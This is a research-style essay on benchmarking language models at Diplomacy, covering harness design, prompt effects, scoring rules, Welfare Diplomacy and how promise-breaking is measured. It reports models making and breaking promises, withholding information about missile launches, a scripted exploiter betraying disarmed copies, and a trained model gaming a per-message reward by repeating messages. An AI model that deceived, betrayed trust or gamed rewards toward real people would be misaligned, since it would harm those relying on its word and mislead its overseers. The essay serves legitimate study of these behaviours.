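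In each negotiation round, all the models write at the same time, either privately to one power or publicly to everyone, and none can reply until the next round. Three rounds are enough for France to propose a deal, Italy to accept it and France to confirm, but barely enough if Italy's answer depends on what Austria promises. People playing at a table can go back and forth as often as they like until time runs out.

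After the last round of talks, each model writes itself a summary of what it agreed to, what it plans to do and whether it intends to keep its agreements. The prompt includes a warning that the full conversation won't be available when the model chooses its orders, so the model may forget a promise it left out of the summary. An observer who sees only the messages and orders can't distinguish this from deliberate betrayal. Asking about intentions also suggests breaking agreements to every model on every turn, including models that might not have thought of it.

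Finally, the model writes its reasoning and a list of orders in standard notation, such as "A PAR - PIC" for an army moving from Paris to Picardy. If it doesn't reply within 30 seconds, or if the reply is garbled or includes an illegal order, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds. In negotiation, the default is to send no message. A hold in the game record can therefore be either a deliberate choice or the result of an invalid or late reply.

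### The benchmark

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues have each one play France, while six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, play the other powers. Each tested model plays 20 games with three negotiation rounds per turn, and a game stops at the end of game year 1925 if nobody has won. At 2025 prices, testing one model cost between $15 for Mistral-Small, which also has 24 billion parameters, and $250 for OpenAI's o3.

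The score combines survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. Averages ranged from 29.4 for Google's small Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for o3, and larger models generally did better. Keeping the seat and the opponents fixed makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then measure only play as France against weak opponents. A model might do worse as Austria, which has enemies on every side.

Duffy and colleagues chose short prompts for the benchmark to see how models play without coaching, but even these prompts contain some. They set the goal of "world domination" and advise models to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. The instructions for writing orders add that holds tend to be wasted. The benchmark therefore can't show how a model would play without encouragement to attack.

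The engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders, depending on the model, even though the models had a menu of the legal ones. A single invalid order can spoil a plan, because a plan usually needs several orders to work together. If errors are independent, a player with six units has a 31% chance of at least one invalid order in a turn at the lower rate and a 60% chance at the higher one. Most models also made more errors per turn as they won territory and gained units, while o3 and o3-pro made hardly any more.

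A legal order can still come from a misreading of the board. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) includes a way to test for this. The test takes 504 recorded Diplomacy turns and changes one power's orders, for example by making all its units hold. A model predicts the next board under the original orders and again under the changed ones. The test then compares the difference between the two predictions with the change the engine produces, counting how often the model misses a real change and how often it predicts one that doesn't happen. One condition repeats the original orders to show how much the predictions vary when the orders stay the same. Anyone building a harness could run a similar test before the first full game to check whether the models understand the text they are given.

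### Changing the words and nothing else

In early games, the models left most of their units where they were, so Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful versions of the instructions.

| Version | What the researchers added | Holds as a share of Mistral-Small's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 58.9% |
| First | Support your own attacks first and allies' moves second | 45.8% |
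| Second | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even a failed attack forces enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Third | Holding never wins; name the centres you will capture; more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

With the third version, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves and just under 10% were supports and convoys, so the model attacked much more often but still seldom combined its units. The claim that holding never wins is also bad advice if a model takes it literally, because an army that holds in Munich with support from Berlin may be the only thing keeping France out.

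Devstral-Small still played better with the third version of the prompt, despite its bad advice, than with the baseline, which gave none. As France, it won 9 of 10 games with the third version and 3 of 10 with the baseline, and it captured nearly twice as many supply centres. Ten games per version is a small sample, but if the prompts made no difference, a gap in wins that large would appear only about 2% of the time. The experiment can't show which part of the new prompt was responsible, because the third version changed the tone, the examples and the planning instructions together.

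Duffy and colleagues also tested some changes separately by replaying a single turn many times with Devstral-Small in all seven seats. Three of the changes increased the share of orders that succeeded, and all three together worked best.

Repeating the legal moves in a short list at the end of the prompt helped, even though the longer description already included them. Adding an explanation of support orders with twelve examples also helped, but strangely, it mostly improved ordinary moves and did little for support orders. The researchers had found that models make more mistakes as the prompt gets longer, yet both changes lengthened it, so the content and position of the text evidently matter as well as its length.

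The third improvement came from deleting the record of earlier orders, which had tended to influence the models' new ones. But players' reputations depend on that record, and a model without it has to rely on its diary, which may be incomplete. A harness tuned to maximize successful orders could therefore be poorly suited to studying trust.

### A ranking of models and their prompts

Prompts don't help all models equally. In August 2025, Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* compared models with basic and aggressive prompts over 20 games as France against weaker opponents. OpenAI's GPT-5, then new, played poorly with the basic prompt and very well with the aggressive one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best of all the models with the basic prompt, and o3 led overall.

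A ranking based only on the basic prompt would have made GPT-5 look like a weak Diplomacy player. Every concludes that GPT-5 is the better choice for someone with time to write a good prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 for someone in a hurry. One game and two styles of prompt are thin evidence for that conclusion, and both models are now more than a year old. But the comparison does show that a Diplomacy ranking applies to a model together with its harness. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in simpler two-player games, where small differences in wording reversed the order of models. It recommends testing several prompts and reporting how much the results vary.

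The prompt also complicates research on honesty or cooperation because it changes the behaviour researchers want to measure. If the instructions call a player's armies "conquistadors", whoever wrote them is partly responsible for a broken truce. A prompt can have this effect without mentioning lying, as the advice to make ambitious demands did in Cooperate to Compete.

Researchers measuring how well a model can play have good reason to look for the prompt that wins most. To study how the model treats its allies, it would be better to start with a prompt that only explains the rules and the goal, then repeat the games with an aggressive version and report both results. If the model keeps its promises under the first prompt and breaks them under the second, the comparison is more useful than either rate alone.

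### Tools and longer memories

Newer harnesses have changed how models get their information. The harness described above selects the information and sends it all at once. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it so that the model has to request information through tools, which are commands it can issue during a turn. The ten tools let it look up the board, its units or their legal orders, consult the rules, send a message, read or write its diary, submit orders, and end the phase (one stage of a turn).

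This is closer to how AI agents work in other settings, and it keeps the prompt short, but it also adds new ways to fail. Yan and colleagues used the harness to train Qwen3, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results so that it repeats what led to them. One of two large training runs stopped improving. The model in that run had not learned to use the tool that ends a phase, as the model in the successful run had. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model in the stalled run was bad at strategy.

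The researchers gave a small reward for each message to encourage negotiation, and late in the successful training run the model began sending the same message repeatedly. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. In a harness like this, the number of messages a model sends is not a good measure of how much it negotiates.

Yan and colleagues then took passages illustrating ten habits of the trained model, such as building coalitions, issuing ultimatums and concentrating on Germany, and added them to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the new prompt and ten without, but the reported averages and spreads give their test result (t = 2.91, p = 0.006) only if there were twenty of each. With ten of each, the p-value would be about 0.05, making the evidence for the gain borderline.

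Longer memory can make an even larger difference. Most harnesses give a model a record of earlier turns but not of earlier games. Xie and colleagues built a system that plays 2,000 practice games with different prompts, keeps the winning prompts and has the model write lessons from finished games. The system stores new lessons, merges similar ones and deletes any that contradict each other. It then puts some of those lessons in the model's prompt at the start of later games, without changing the model itself.

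Across five two-player games, this raised GPT-4o mini's average win rate against three other models from 25.1% to 49.5%. In a simple trading game, the rate rose from 31.3% to 54.9%. Results also varied much less between runs. The gains may not be as large in Diplomacy, where a lesson about one opponent may not apply to the other five. GPT-4o mini is also an old, weak model with plenty of room to improve, so stronger models may gain less. But a model with notes from 2,000 games is no longer playing "out of the box", and comparing it with a model that has none mostly measures the value of practice.

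### What to disclose

Two experiments in which a model "played Diplomacy" can differ greatly, so a reader needs at least the following details to judge the results.

- The full text of every prompt, including examples and personas, and which players received it. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, each with a character drawn from historical and philosophical texts. If one state proves more treacherous than another, the difference may come from its character or its place on the map, since the model is the same.
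- The description of the board, with a sample from a real game. The sample should show which legal orders the model can see and whether they include supports for other powers.
- The rules for reading the model's replies, and what counts as an error. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, allows formal ceasefires and records any conventional attack during one as an illegal action. A high error count there could mean that a model misunderstood the rules or that it tried to break a truce.
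- The time limit, the number of retries and the order that replaces a missing one. The report should also say how often each model needed the replacement, because a slow model could otherwise pass for a cautious one.
- What the model remembers, and who wrote it. In *Age of LLM* the model starts each turn with no memory of its own, and has only what the harness supplies. Under such conditions, a model can't be expected to hold a grudge or honour an old favour unless the prompt mentions it.
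- How many rounds of messages there are, how long messages can be and what they may contain. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy with five rounds per phase, two more than Duffy and colleagues allow, but its players do not reveal specific orders in their messages. A promise such as "my army in Tyrolia will support you into Munich" would therefore not appear, and a count of broken promises from those games could not be compared with one from ordinary full-press play.

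Readers can answer many of these questions from published code, and Duffy and colleagues have released their code and game data. The paper still has to state which version of the prompts produced each result, because the same code can run different versions, and changing the prompts took Devstral-Small from cautious play and three wins to aggressive play and nine wins.

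## Choosing a scoring rule

Suppose a game stops in its final year with four powers left, holding 14, 9, 6 and 5 supply centres. Nobody has won, because that takes 18 centres. A scoring rule is a formula that gives each player a number, so that a researcher can still compare them. The rule also determines what a sensible player should aim for. A player with five centres might defend them, gamble on a comeback or help somebody else win, depending on how the rule scores each result.

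Human tournaments have the same problem. Games often stop at an agreed year, and outright wins are rare, according to Agar in *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995*. The World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* page lists about 50 ways of dealing with this, most of which reward draws, centres, rank or some mixture. Players' arguments about these systems are useful to researchers because competitive players soon find out what a rule really rewards. According to *How to Play Diplomacy* (2018), anyone who wants to do well in a tournament will play to its scoring system.

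### One position, six results

Under winner-take-all, a solo earns everything and any other result earns nothing, so all four players in the example get zero.

Draw-size scoring also gives all the points to a solo winner, but if the game ends in a draw, the surviving players divide the points equally. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of posts on a Diplomacy blog, traces the simplest version to Calhamer, the game's inventor. In that version, a solo win is worth one point, and each player in a four-way draw gets a quarter of a point.

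Sum of squares, the rule in CICERO's league, takes the number of centres into account:

share = (own centres)² ÷ (sum of every player's centres²)

The leader's square is 196 and the four squares add up to 338, so the leader gets 58.0%.

Rank-based systems mainly reward finishing ahead of other players. Harris, in *C-Diplo*, describes a French system that divides 100 points per game. Each of the seven players gets one point for taking part and one for each centre, and the top three get bonuses of 38, 14 and 7. A solo winner takes all 100.

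Many tournaments combine these ideas. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), the rules for the world championship, gives ten points per centre, gives a sole leader two more per centre, and splits 60 points equally among the survivors. A solo earns 400 points.

| Rule | 14 centres | 9 centres | 6 centres | 5 centres | A solo would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, solo required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
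| Most centres at the time limit wins | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Draw-size | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Sum of squares | 58.0 | 24.0 | 10.7 | 7.4 | 100 |
| C-Diplo | 53 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 100 |
| World DipCon 2025 | 183 | 105 | 75 | 65 | 400 |

The official rules don't settle which of these is right. In an earlier edition, Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules*, a game can end only in a solo or in a draw that all survivors share equally. The current rulebook from Renegade Game Studios keeps both endings but adds that if the players set a turn or time limit, whoever has the most centres at the limit wins. With such a limit, the leader in the example would get a quarter of the points from an agreed draw, but could refuse the draw and win by holding the lead until the limit.

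### What the players fight over

Draw-size scoring gives strong players a reason to eliminate weak ones, a practice players call draw-whittling. If the three largest powers in the example eliminate the smallest, each of their shares rises from 25% to 33.3%, no matter who captures its centres. *Tournament Scoring* also attributes dull games to the rule, since a player who is sure of a place in a four-way draw has little reason to risk it by attacking an ally.

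In *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974), Calhamer defended equal shares in a draw. He argued that a tiny power that survives must have something in its favour, such as a strong position or a powerful friend. Larger powers that object can refuse the draw and try to eliminate it. Equal shares also give the smallest power a reason to keep fighting, which matters because its collapse might let the leader win.

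Under sum of squares, a leader with a given number of centres scores most when the other centres are spread evenly among its rivals. A power with 17 centres gets 50% if a single rival holds the other 17, but 85.5% if they are divided as evenly as possible among six rivals. The leader in the example should therefore attack the runner-up. Taking two centres from the nine-centre power would raise the leader's share from 58.0% to 69.9%. If the smallest power were eliminated instead, and its five centres went two to the leader, two to the runner-up and one to the third power, the leader's share would rise only to 60.1%.

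The drawback is that small powers get almost nothing. A contributor to *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, a 2019 discussion on the website webDiplomacy, points out that a one-centre power gets 1/546 of the points if the other two survivors hold 17 and 16 centres. Its only unit may be what stops a solo, yet the power has hardly any reason to keep defending. Under draw-size scoring, it would get a third of the points.

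Some tournaments reduce the effect of squaring. *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, the rules of the ManorCon convention, replaces S², where S is a power's number of centres, with S² + 4S + 16. This raises the smallest power's score in the 17–16–1 game from 0.2 to 2.6 points out of 100 and lowers the leader's score in the 14–9–6–5 game from 58.0 to 45.7.

C-Diplo rewards rank far more than the number of centres. If two allies finish first and second with 11 and 10 centres, they get 50 and 25 points. Harris notes that a skilled player doesn't need to destroy an ally and can just finish one centre ahead. A sole leader with six centres gets 45 points, while two players tied on 17 centres get 44 each by the published bonuses. Harris gives the figure for the tie as 39.

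Whether a truce loses a player points thus depends on the scoring rule. Four players who keep the peace until the end lose nothing under draw-size scoring if none of them could have eliminated another, but under sum-of-squares scoring the strongest may give up a large share of the points. Two experiments with different rules could find different betrayal rates for the same model if the model is told how its game will be scored.

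### The Game Score

Duffy and colleagues wrote a new rule for their benchmark, in which the tested model plays France and games stop after 1925:

Game Score = years survived + centres held + (for a solo only) years between the win and the final year

The published averages imply that the formula counts years from 1900, so a player still alive in 1925 gets 25 points for survival. A solo winner also gets all 25, even if the game ended early.

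| France's result | Survival | Centres | Early-win bonus | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo in 1915 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |
| Solo in 1925 | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| 17 centres in 1925 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| 3 centres in 1925 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| Elimination in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Unlike winner-take-all, this scoring rule separates models that never win, which is useful because twenty games per model would otherwise produce many zeros. But it also rewards survival heavily, since sitting still with three centres earns more than half as much as a solo win in 1915.

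Suppose France has three centres and can either defend them until 1925, for 28 points, or try a risky attack. The attack leads to a solo in 1915 with probability p, and otherwise to elimination in 1910. It is worth trying only if

53p + 10(1 − p) > 28

so p must be more than 18/43, or about 42%. Under winner-take-all, any chance at all is enough, because defending earns nothing. Draw-size scoring sets the threshold at 25% if the alternative is a four-way draw. Under sum of squares it is about 2.6% if the other survivors hold 14, 9 and 8 centres. A model that defends in this position is cautious to a fault under two of these rules and quite right under the other two, unless its chances are unusually good.

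The value of winning also shrinks as the final year approaches. A solo in 1915 scores 11 points more than finishing with 17 centres in 1925, but a solo in 1925 scores only one point more. A model with 17 centres in the last year therefore has little incentive to take an eighteenth, although doing so is the whole object of ordinary Diplomacy.

Under the Game Score, a player can even gain by postponing a win, because there is no limit on the number of centres counted. If France could win with 18 centres in 1915 or 21 in 1916, waiting would lose one point of bonus but add three for centres. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments*, written from experience of organised play, recommends counting no more than 18 centres, partly to discourage players who are sure of winning from delaying the end to collect more.

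Tournaments sometimes award points for survival too, but usually give it less weight than the Game Score does. WorldDipCon XIV's *BoruCon Scoring* gives two points for each year survived, so a player who lasts through 1907 gets 14, compared with a 40-point bonus for first place. ManorCon gives eliminated players a tenth of a point per year on a scale of 100. In the Game Score, surviving to 1925 is worth more than any number of centres short of a solo.

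An average Game Score is therefore hard to interpret. The lowest average in the 2025 benchmark, 29.4, is what France would get by surviving every game with four or five centres. The highest, 41.2, could come from finishing every game with about 16 centres, or from a mixture of early wins and poor finishes. Only the individual results can distinguish these very different players.

### Kingmakers and the last turn

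A player who can no longer win may still be able to decide who does. Diplomacy players call this kingmaking. The temptation to do it depends on whether a draw scores more than a loss to another player's solo win.

Calhamer describes a postal game in which three players were left with 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader one centre, but wanted only a win or a draw. The player with 6 would have liked to finish second, but couldn't attack the runner-up without letting the leader win at once. So the two weaker players joined forces and held out for a three-way draw. Whether the runner-up should make the same choice in another game depends on the scoring rule.

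| Rule | Runner-up's score if the line holds (17–11–6) | If the runner-up lets the leader win (18–10–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 33.3 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 27.1 | 0 |
| C-Diplo | 26 | 0 |
| World DipCon 2025 | 130 | 40 |
| Game Score, ending in 1925 | 36 | 35 |

Strict winner-take-all scoring, often considered the purest version of Diplomacy, gives a runner-up who can no longer win no reason to resist the leader, so it may as well reward a friend or punish an enemy. The Game Score gives it almost as little reason to resist, since it doesn't penalize letting another player win. Taken literally, it even credits a survivor with all 25 years when somebody else wins in 1915.

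Calhamer also saw how a leader could exploit players who value second place. The leader can offer to help them get it, because that doesn't prevent the leader from winning, as a draw would. If a model playing Austria helps Russia reach 18 centres in return for a promise of second place, it may have made a good bargain under a rule that rewards second place, even though an observer might call it gullible.

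A different problem with rank-based systems is that one centre can change the order. Suppose four players are about to finish on 12, 11, 6 and 5 centres, and the runner-up takes one from the leader. Under C-Diplo the old leader drops from 51 points to 26. Under sum of squares the drop is only from 44.2 to 37.1, and under draw-size scoring nothing changes. When British players first encountered C-Diplo at a 1998 championship, some complained that another player had thrown away centres in the last season to put somebody else first. Harris suggested that the losers had been less diplomatic than the winners. For a researcher, though, a score that depends so much on a third player's grudge is a noisy measure of the leader's skill.

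These problems get worse when players know which turn is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so a player can attack an ally's undefended centre and keep it. Allies who expect this will move units back to guard their borders a turn earlier, which may end the alliance sooner. Players can only seize centres their units can reach, which limits the damage, but *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* reports a player colluding with another to grab five or six centres on the final move.

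In Duffy and colleagues' harness, the prompt that describes the board also shows the year in which the game will end. A betrayal in autumn 1925 is therefore much weaker evidence of a treacherous disposition than one in 1905, and a study that pools the two will conflate disposition with the effect of knowing that the game is about to end.

In the last round of the 2025 world championship, the directors set a secret stopping time between 1:30 and 3:30 in the afternoon. An experimenter could do much the same by drawing the final year at random and giving the models only the range. Games would vary more in length, which matters if the score includes years survived, but a model could no longer identify when retaliation had become impossible.

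### Welfare Diplomacy

Every rule so far starts from a game in which players compete for 34 centres. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) introduces a variant in which centres can also earn points. A power can keep fewer units than it has centres, and each winter it earns one Welfare Point for every centre that isn't supporting a unit. The game lasts a fixed number of years, even if a power reaches 18 centres. It has no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

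If France holds five centres and keeps two units, it earns three points that winter. If it disbands both, it earns five, but Germany could then take Paris unopposed. So each player gains points by disarming, but the risk is small only if its neighbours disarm too.

Mukobi and colleagues wanted to measure cooperation among all seven players, which isn't possible under draw-size scoring or sum of squares because both divide a fixed total. They also considered ending the game after a set number of years and scoring each player by the square root of its number of centres. That would make conquest less attractive, but they expected players to take the unowned centres and then hold their positions, which requires little cooperation. Disarming requires more, since the players have to agree when to do it and how to respond if someone cheats.

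They proved that such an agreement can hold on a simplified map where each of at least six players has one home centre and one unowned centre beside it. The players take the unowned centres, disband all their units in an agreed winter, and together seize the centres of anyone who breaks the agreement. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own plan, unless the players agree to disarm with exactly two years left. A cheat then has time to take undefended centres, and the others don't have time to respond. Everyone earns more if the agreed winter comes earlier.

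Mukobi and colleagues put copies of one model in all seven seats for ten game years, with five games per condition. They measured the result by Nash welfare, the seventh root of the product of the players' points per year. It is zero if any player has no points, so a group can't score well by letting six players prosper at the expense of one. For comparison, they wrote an ideal policy in which the players divide the centres almost equally in the first year and disband their units at once. Six powers then earn five points a year and Italy earns four.

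GPT-4 scored highest, and both it and Claude 2.0 did better than players that chose orders at random. Many of the other models, all from 2023 or earlier, did no better than random play. GPT-4's players typically announced peaceful intentions, took unowned centres without much argument and began to disband units. Welfare tended to be higher with more rounds of messages, and removing messages lowered it considerably.

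Peace among copies was fragile, and a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The researchers built the exploiter to play like GPT-4 until the others had ten or fewer units between them, or until three years had passed. It then switched to Anthony and colleagues' program, which was trained for no-press conquest. Once it had more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to disarming and collected its points. In one of these games, England lost a home centre to Germany and still wrote in its private reasoning that all the powers, Germany included, were "prioritizing welfare". Turkey remained optimistic about peace after Russia had taken all of Turkey's centres.

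The researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the examples show a problem with scoring on welfare alone. A model that disarms whatever its neighbours do will score very well when every player is a copy of it, because no copy takes advantage of it. High welfare is good evidence of cooperative skill only if the model also defends itself when another player cheats.

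Mukobi and colleagues also compared the two versions and found that GPT-4's players took centres from each other much more often in standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy. In one standard game, Germany told France that it would seize Brest as a "defensive move". In the five self-play games they read closely, the researchers never saw Welfare Diplomacy players consider an attack. The comparison is good evidence that the same model can look warlike or peaceful depending on the objective, although the prompts differed as well as the points. Even the standard games contained far less fighting than games between people usually do.

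Skilled humans might not play so peacefully. When the researchers described the variant on Diplomacy forums, respondents expected more cooperation than usual but thought it very unlikely that all seven players would make an early agreement and keep it. They expected stabs near the end. One worried that a country could retreat behind an unbreakable defensive line, disband its spare units and collect points while ignoring everyone else. None of the respondents had played the variant, and it has no established community of strong players to compare models with.

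In 2026, *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* used the variant to study machine translation. Copies of Gemma 4 31B played all seven powers in four-year games. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, and the other three powers wrote in German, French or Arabic. One of five translation models translated messages between the two groups. Removing messages or replacing them with noise lowered Nash welfare, which supports the earlier finding that meaningful conversation matters.

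Average welfare hardly changed with the translator, while failed orders and clashes between units varied more. The translators sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament", and across 75 games this error correlated with more clashes (0.34) but was almost unrelated to average welfare (−0.04). A study that reported only the players' points would have missed the damage. The games also lasted only four years, and the same confusion might have led to war in longer ones.

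### The score and the prompt

A scoring rule can only influence a model that knows about it. Experimenters choose the formula in the analysis code and the goal in the prompt separately, and can easily let the two become inconsistent.

Duffy and colleagues set a winner-take-all goal in their instructions for writing orders: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." But they rank the models by the Game Score, which gives 28 points for surviving with three centres. In the earlier example, where France can gamble on a 10% chance of a solo, a model that follows the prompt should attack and will score 14.3 on average, while a model that disregards the prompt and defends will score 28. The benchmark would therefore rank the model that disregarded its instructions far above the one that followed them.

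The 2025 ranking may still be right, since stronger models may well do better under either goal, and France usually has safer ways to grow than an all-or-nothing attack. But a low score could come from poor planning or from taking "nothing else will do" seriously, and readers can't distinguish the two from the average. The mismatch also affects how the models treat each other. The opponents receive the same standard instructions, so each has a reason to break an alliance that the Game Score would reward it for keeping.

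A model that is told nothing about the score has to guess what a stopped game is worth, and human players disagree about that. Calhamer describes a long-running dispute between a "Win Only" school, which accepted only a draw as an alternative to winning, and a "Strong Second" school, which gave credit for finishing behind a winner. A model could have picked up either view from its training data. If one model fights for a draw and another settles for second, they may be equally skilled but pursuing different goals.

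A model may not adopt an objective even when it is stated clearly. Mukobi and colleagues explained the Welfare Diplomacy rules in the prompt, but one model playing Austria noted that France was leading on points and that Austria had to remain competitive, as if the game had a winner. It then disbanded its last unit to catch up, although Germany was already attacking other powers.

The simplest safeguard is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, with a worked example, and ask the model before the game to choose between two finishes. If it chooses a 10% chance of a solo over a guaranteed 28 points under the Game Score, it has misunderstood the rule. Researchers who want to see what models pursue by themselves can reasonably leave the rule out, but the results will then reflect the models' preferences as well as their ability.

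It also takes almost no effort to publish each game's raw result: who won and when, who was eliminated and when, and how many centres each survivor held. Readers can then apply another rule. Suppose one model finishes every game in 1925 with ten centres, while another wins half its games in 1915 and is eliminated by 1910 in the rest. The first leads by 35 to 31.5 on the Game Score, but the second leads by 50% to 0% under winner-take-all.

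## Counting promises, lies and betrayals

Researchers usually give a single percentage for how often models lie in Diplomacy. That figure tends to mix deliberate deceit with changes of mind and mistakes, in proportions that differ between experiments.

### Lies, stabs and mistakes

Suppose Italy promises France that its army in Tyrolia will support the attack on Munich, but when the orders are revealed, the army does something else. At least four things could have happened.

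| | What Italy did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Told France that Austria had agreed to stay out of Tyrolia, when Austria had refused | The message, and a record of what Italy knew when it sent it |
| Promise made in bad faith | Offered the support while already planning to use the army elsewhere | The message, and private reasoning from before Italy sent it |
| Broken promise | Could have given the support but chose another order | The message, the orders, and a check that the promised order was legal |
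| Failed promise | Meant to give the support but forgot it or wrote the order wrongly | The message, the model's raw reply, the engine's error log and the model's notes |

In the classic stab, a player makes a promise in bad faith and then breaks it, but bad faith and broken promises don't always occur together. Italy might promise France support while planning to cheat, then get nervous about Germany and give the support after all. A comparison of messages with orders would show a kept promise. Or Italy might mean the promise and change its mind an hour later because Austria made a better offer. France would lose Munich just as if Italy had planned the betrayal, but Italy wasn't lying when it wrote the message.

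Failed promises are easy to miss because the harness turns illegal and late orders into holds. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar problem in a benchmark of four games and an auction. A limit on answer length caused some models to return nothing, and the software silently filled in a fixed action. This made the published strategic profile of one model, Kimi K2, invalid.

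None of the four categories covers withholding information. In the war game *Age of LLM*, models announced about 48% of their missile launches. They mentioned building the silo much less often than other routine actions, and filled their messages with economic small talk instead. CICERO also sometimes left out information when an honest answer would have hurt its position, according to Dharna and colleagues. A count of lies would miss both cases because neither involves a false sentence.

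Researchers can ask human players whether their messages are truthful. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had experienced players exchange messages that both the sender and the receiver labelled for truthfulness. The resulting dataset, *Diplomacy*, contains 17,289 messages from 12 games. The sender's label records whether the sender believed the message, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess. Studies of models mostly rely on using another model to estimate this.

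### A promise tracker

Duffy and colleagues built the best-documented tracker of this kind for Diplomacy and applied it to four models from 2025, each playing France in eight games. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o reads France's messages, marks the ones that contain a promise and sorts them into four types: defence (non-aggression pacts and protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (joint attacks) and support (backing another player's units). If it finds several possible promises, the tracker keeps only the one in which that copy is most confident. A second copy then reads the promise and France's next orders and decides whether France kept its word.

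The betrayal rate is the share of these promises that the second judge labels as broken. The bracketed figures in the table are each type's share of the model's promises. The overall rates for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are weighted averages of the other columns.

| Model | All promises | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.2% | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
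| Qwen3 | about 44% | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral-Small | about 46% | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 51.2% | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

Kimi K2 comes out as the least reliable model partly because nearly half its promises are for joint attacks, which every model breaks most of the time. If it had made promises in the same proportions as Qwen3 and broken each type as often as it did, it would have broken about 47% of them overall, and the gap between the two models would have shrunk from seven points to three. Most of the gap with Gemini 2.5 Flash remains after the same adjustment. Eight games is also a small sample, and the rate varied widely from game to game for every model except Kimi K2.

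The judge's instructions define promises broadly, including suggestions that begin with "Let's" and conditional offers. If France writes "Let's both attack Munich", Italy declines and France calls off the attack, the tracker can record a betrayal. The same can happen if France offers to leave Piedmont provided that Italy leaves Venice, but Italy stays and so France does too. The second judge's instructions require it to check the sender's later actions, but not whether the other side met the condition.

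However, the tracker misses slow betrayals because it looks only one turn ahead. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy in autumn 1906 to pull back its armies. In return, it offered to move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and suggested that peace could follow. Italy complied fully. In spring 1908, Kimi K2 used the army in Tuscany to invade. If that army had moved to Tuscany on schedule, the next orders kept the promise, and the invasion came too late to be counted as breaking it.

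Betrayal rates also depend on opportunity. Duffy and colleagues found higher rates against immediate neighbours, and suggest that neighbours are both natural allies and eventual rivals. But France can't attack Turkey in 1902, so a French promise of peace to Turkey is very easy to keep. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* can account for opportunity because it uses small games with known payoffs. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time on average when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them at the group's expense. A Diplomacy tracker would need to estimate what each betrayal was worth to make the same comparison.

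### Are broken support promises strategic?

All four models broke most of their promises of support and joint attack but kept most of their promises of defence and neutrality. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models are beginning to consider strategic drawbacks, keeping promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit their freedom. They could be right, since a player who uses an army to support a neighbour gives up that army's own move and so has a selfish reason to back out.

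But a player with no strategy would produce much the same pattern. A model that chose its orders with no record of the talks would keep most of its promises of neutrality, because leaving its units in place is enough to do so, but would break nearly all its promises of support, because each requires one exact order. Mistral-Small left its units in place in 58.9% of its orders under the original prompt, and holding is consistent with a non-aggression pact but breaks a promise of support.

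Support orders are also the hardest for models. Duffy and colleagues report that models rarely used them and often wrote invalid ones. The menu of legal orders also omitted the supports that a player would promise to an ally. The second judge's instructions list failing to provide promised support as a way of breaking a promise, so by design the tracker does not separate promises a model was unable to keep from those it chose to break.

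Qwen3 kept 25.6% of its support promises, and invalid orders alone probably can't explain all the failures. If half of its attempts to keep promises had been invalid, it would have tried to keep only about 51% of them. For invalid orders to explain every failure, about three quarters of the attempts would have to have been invalid. The engine rejected only 6% to 14% of orders overall, and although the rate for supports was presumably higher, three quarters would be far higher. The remaining failures could be betrayal, forgetting, or suggestions that the judge mistook for promises.

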